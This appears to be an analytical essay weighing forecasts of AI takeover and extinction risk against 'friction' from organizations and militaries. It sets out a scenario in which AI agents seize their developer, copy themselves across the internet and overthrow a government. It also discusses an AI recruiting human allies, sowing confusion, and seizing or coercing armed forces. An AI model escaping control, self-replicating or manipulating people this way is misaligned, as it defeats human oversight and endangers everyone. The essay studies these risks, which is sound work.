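In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and of roughly even odds if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he means that AI systems make the important decisions and that nobody could stop them, any more than an ordinary person could stop the US military. In an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless companies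 slow down. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board.

Christiano's scenario involves few of the organizations that would slow an outsider. As summarized in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built them and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the American government. The agents don't need anyone to approve a site or lend them money. If only a tenth of Christiano's 10 percent estimate depends on organizations, the illustrative discount lowers it to about 9 percent.

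Christiano does expect the people defending against an AI to face difficulties too. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut the AI down, people in the street might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. In Berlin in 1920, officials could refuse Kapp because they knew who the lawful chancellor was. The confusion Christiano describes would make such refusals much harder. He also doubts that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough to catch a problem in time. His estimate therefore assumes that implementation gaps hinder the defenders more than the AI.

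Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026). His reasons concern alignment. He says Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and isn't clearly on track to get one. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that he considers the risk from current models low and worries about future ones that could improve themselves. These reasons don't show how much his estimate already allows for friction, so an analyst who lowered it to account for friction might count the same friction twice.

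Hubinger's estimate is about extinction, which an AI that still needed technicians would have good reason to avoid. Someone who agrees with Timothy B. Lee that self-sufficient AI is probably fifty years away should therefore lower a ten-year estimate of extinction a lot, but lower an estimate of takeover much less.

Ten percent is a common estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Such estimates agree less than they seem to, because they cover different events and periods. A 10 percent risk of takeover every year would compound to 65 percent over a decade, whereas Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10 percent covers all the years to 2070. Axios quotes the complaint that people who give such numbers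 are "just giving you their gut feeling". Dividing an estimate into routes to catastrophe can reveal that two people with the same number expect completely different things to happen, though it doesn't turn a gut feeling into a measurement.

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a company in the US military, thinks friction makes the worst scenarios improbable. His *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) considers three ways for an AI to defeat an army. The AI could seize the army's weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten the army's leaders into giving up. Steckler's company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Even AI agents that controlled the whole internet and power grid could have disabled virtually none of it, because it was offline and people operated it. Before an AI could seize such an army's weapons, the army would have to replace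 them with systems that an AI could control, and armies adopt new technology slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

Steckler's evidence fills a gap in the sceptical case, since the Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI. He knows how an army treats its equipment, and his evidence is a strong reason to doubt a military takeover within a year or two. It is a weaker reason to doubt one in the 2030s, because armies may buy new equipment faster if they fear that an enemy is ahead. His third way also needs no new equipment, only a lawful president who relies on an AI and orders the troops to stay in their barracks.

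Steckler also relies on "compounding unlikelihood", the idea that many unlikely events must all happen. This applies to the steps within each of the three ways of defeating an army, but an AI would need only one of the three to work. If each had an independent 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 14 percent. Steckler's view resembles the case in the illustrative calculation where 90 percent of the probability comes from scenarios that depend on organizations, which leaves about a third of the original estimate. To justify a much lower estimate, an analyst would also have to show that an AI couldn't gain power without fighting an army.

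Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the Knight essay with Sayash Kapoor, says in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that their view holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance if AI begins to improve itself. The sceptics' discount therefore depends partly on how likely such a discontinuity is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

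If a world with an explosion is four times as dangerous as one without, half of the total risk lies in the explosion, even at Erdil's 20 percent chance of one. Suppose that 10 percent of the risk in the world with an explosion runs through organizations, and 90 percent of the risk in the world without one. Friction would then leave 63 percent of the original estimate, or 81 percent if the chance of an explosion were 50 percent. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree a great deal about the next two years, but the discount for friction differs less between them than between Christiano's scenario and Steckler's.
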